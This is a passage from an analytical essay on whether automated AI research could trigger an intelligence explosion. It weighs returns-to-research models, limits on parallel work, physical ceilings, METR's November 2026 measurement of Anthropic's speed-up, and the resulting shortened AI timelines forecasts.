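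An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit total research. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks substitute for each other, AI that can do half of the tasks could raise total research at most sixfold, even with unlimited compute. At 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the number of AI researchers does not grow.

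To measure capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He then estimates how research time is spread over tasks of different lengths from the 96 tasks for which METR has human times. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The return on capability is

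r(capability) = ksh/((1 − σ)n)

Here h is the growth rate of the horizon, s is the share of that growth due to software, and n is the growth rate of research staff. The constant k comes from the spread of task lengths, and σ measures how easily tasks replace each other. With his central values, this is

1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93/(0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The return on efficiency is only 1.07, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. He cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion.

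The capability estimate is less reliable than it appears. If much of a company's research consists of long projects without a checkable answer, unlike METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates less than 60% of the remaining work. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, which makes an explosion look too easy. It may make an explosion look too hard by counting AI that chooses research directions better than any human only as a gain in efficiency.

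### Limits to parallel research

Under the research equation, enough researchers can produce any pace of progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually several times.

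AI research has similar limits. Many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs but do not shorten each one. A million AI researchers also need a million useful tasks and a way to combine the results. Trammell calls the tools that make this possible, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents, "parallelization technology". Whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology, limits useful research input.

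A simple way to add his idea to the research equation is to let the number of researchers who can usefully work at once rise as A^p. His three cases then look like this:

- If p is at least 1, coordination keeps up with the number of AI researchers, and the usual condition applies.
- If p is between 1/r and 1, growth still accelerates, but more slowly.
- If p is 1/r or less, growth never accelerates, although it may settle at a faster rate than before.

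With an r of 1.2, p has to exceed 0.83, which means that each doubling of software efficiency would have to raise the number of researchers who can work productively in parallel by at least 78%. Past estimates of r are still partly useful, because an r below 1 rules out an explosion on fixed inputs. But an r above 1 is no longer enough to show that an explosion would happen, because the estimates come from a period when human researchers were so scarce that the limit on parallel work rarely mattered.

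AIs doing research may be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since they can share code and experiment logs and start from identical knowledge. Trammell thinks this could cause a large one-time jump in the number of researchers that can work together. But identical researchers also tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

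Nobody has measured p, but Trammell proposes an experiment in which researchers give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and compare their progress over a fixed period. This would separate the limits on parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

### Physical ceilings

Finite chips and energy also limit growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind the case for an explosion lack enough support. Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to turn any hyperbolic growth into an S-shaped curve long before a singularity, though they do not know at what point growth would start to slow.

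A ceiling matters most when feedback is weak. If L is the highest possible efficiency, the feedback equation becomes

dA/dt = kA^(a+b)(1 − A/L)

Suppose the ceiling is about 1,000 times today's efficiency and b is 0.5. With an r of 1.2, the percentage growth rate peaks when efficiency reaches one-eleventh of the ceiling, at only 1.4 times its initial value. With an r of 2, it peaks at 12 times its initial value. An r slightly above 1 therefore produces a dramatic acceleration only if efficiency has a great deal of room to improve, and estimates of r don't measure how much room it has.

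### How research could surge without feedback

Total growth can also accelerate because a fast-growing part makes up more of the total. According to figures collected in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, AI companies' revenue, for example, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined rate would have risen with Anthropic's share even if neither company had sped up.

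In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) apply this reasoning to research. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. If human effort grows 5% a year, that is a 26-fold annual increase for AI. AI labour adds little to the total while it is small, but once it is comparable to human labour, the total starts to grow about as fast as AI labour does.

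The surge would occur even on much slower trends. Suppose AI labour has caught up with human research labour and grows only 2.5-fold a year. Total research effort would rise by 78% in the first year, and its growth would approach 150% a year as the human share shrank. In the research equation, the rate of technological growth eventually becomes proportional to the growth rate of research effort, whatever the value of r. If research effort grew by 150% a year instead of 5%, technology would eventually advance about 19 times as fast. Making a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow by only 63% a year.

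This argument is stronger than Good's in one respect, because it works even if AI never speeds up its own development. But it assumes that AI labour can replace human researchers, and that the need for laboratories, materials and time for experiments does not hold back progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect faster gains in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics. The forecast of a century of progress in a decade is therefore more plausible for software than for technology as a whole.

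### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment is the best direct evidence on premise 4. It compares how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025, using the company's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. Steady exponential growth in effective compute appears as a straight line on this kind of index, so a steeper slope indicates faster growth. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published an estimate of about 1.7, and adding unreleased models raised it.

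Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, though METR considers this number very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post about one of Anthropic's models, quotes the company as crediting an earlier jump in ability to human research, not help from AI. The period before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the speed-up in other work.

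Anthropic's staff report much larger gains for themselves. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers very little weight. Diminishing returns to research input explain part of the gap. If a is 0.5 in the research equation, doubling the pace of progress takes four times as much research input, so large gains for individuals can produce a modest gain for the company.

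Besides the polls, there is some evidence from merged code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in mid-2026 as before they had AI. Kwa argues from this in a post for METR, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, that coding agents had more than doubled the output of individual researchers, although some of his colleagues disagree. According to Epoch AI, the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's coding agent merged code that took very high effort rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year.

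Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking much of METR's roughly 100-page assessment, including its analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR also found that Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

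If METR is right, AI already feeds back into AI research, so Good's mechanism is real. But a single doubling of the pace cannot show whether r is above 1. An r above 1 would mean that progress accelerates even without more staff or compute, but AI companies have kept adding both, and people still direct the research. Zvi notes that a naive extrapolation leads to fully automated AI research in less than a year, but that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

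### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply five days after METR's assessment. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

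The evidence for the 2027 date is partly a measured trend, since the forecast changed mainly because of an estimated speed-up at one company. The date holds only if that speed-up continues or increases, and the quality of the estimate depends on data that the public cannot see. Moving the forecast by more than a year on this basis is reasonable if the previous forecast included almost no acceleration, but a correction to this one estimate could move it back.

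The forecast for virtually all tasks relies much more on feedback. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will rise from 27 hours in November 2026 to about two months of work by the end of 2027. AI that completes half of such tasks would be extremely useful, but far from beating top experts at nearly everything. To get there by then, AI researchers would have to speed up progress well beyond the present trend. Tadepalli notes that the AI Futures Project expects much of this speedup to come from superhuman "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions. Time horizons and efficiency trends do not measure that ability directly, so this part of the forecast depends on judgement.
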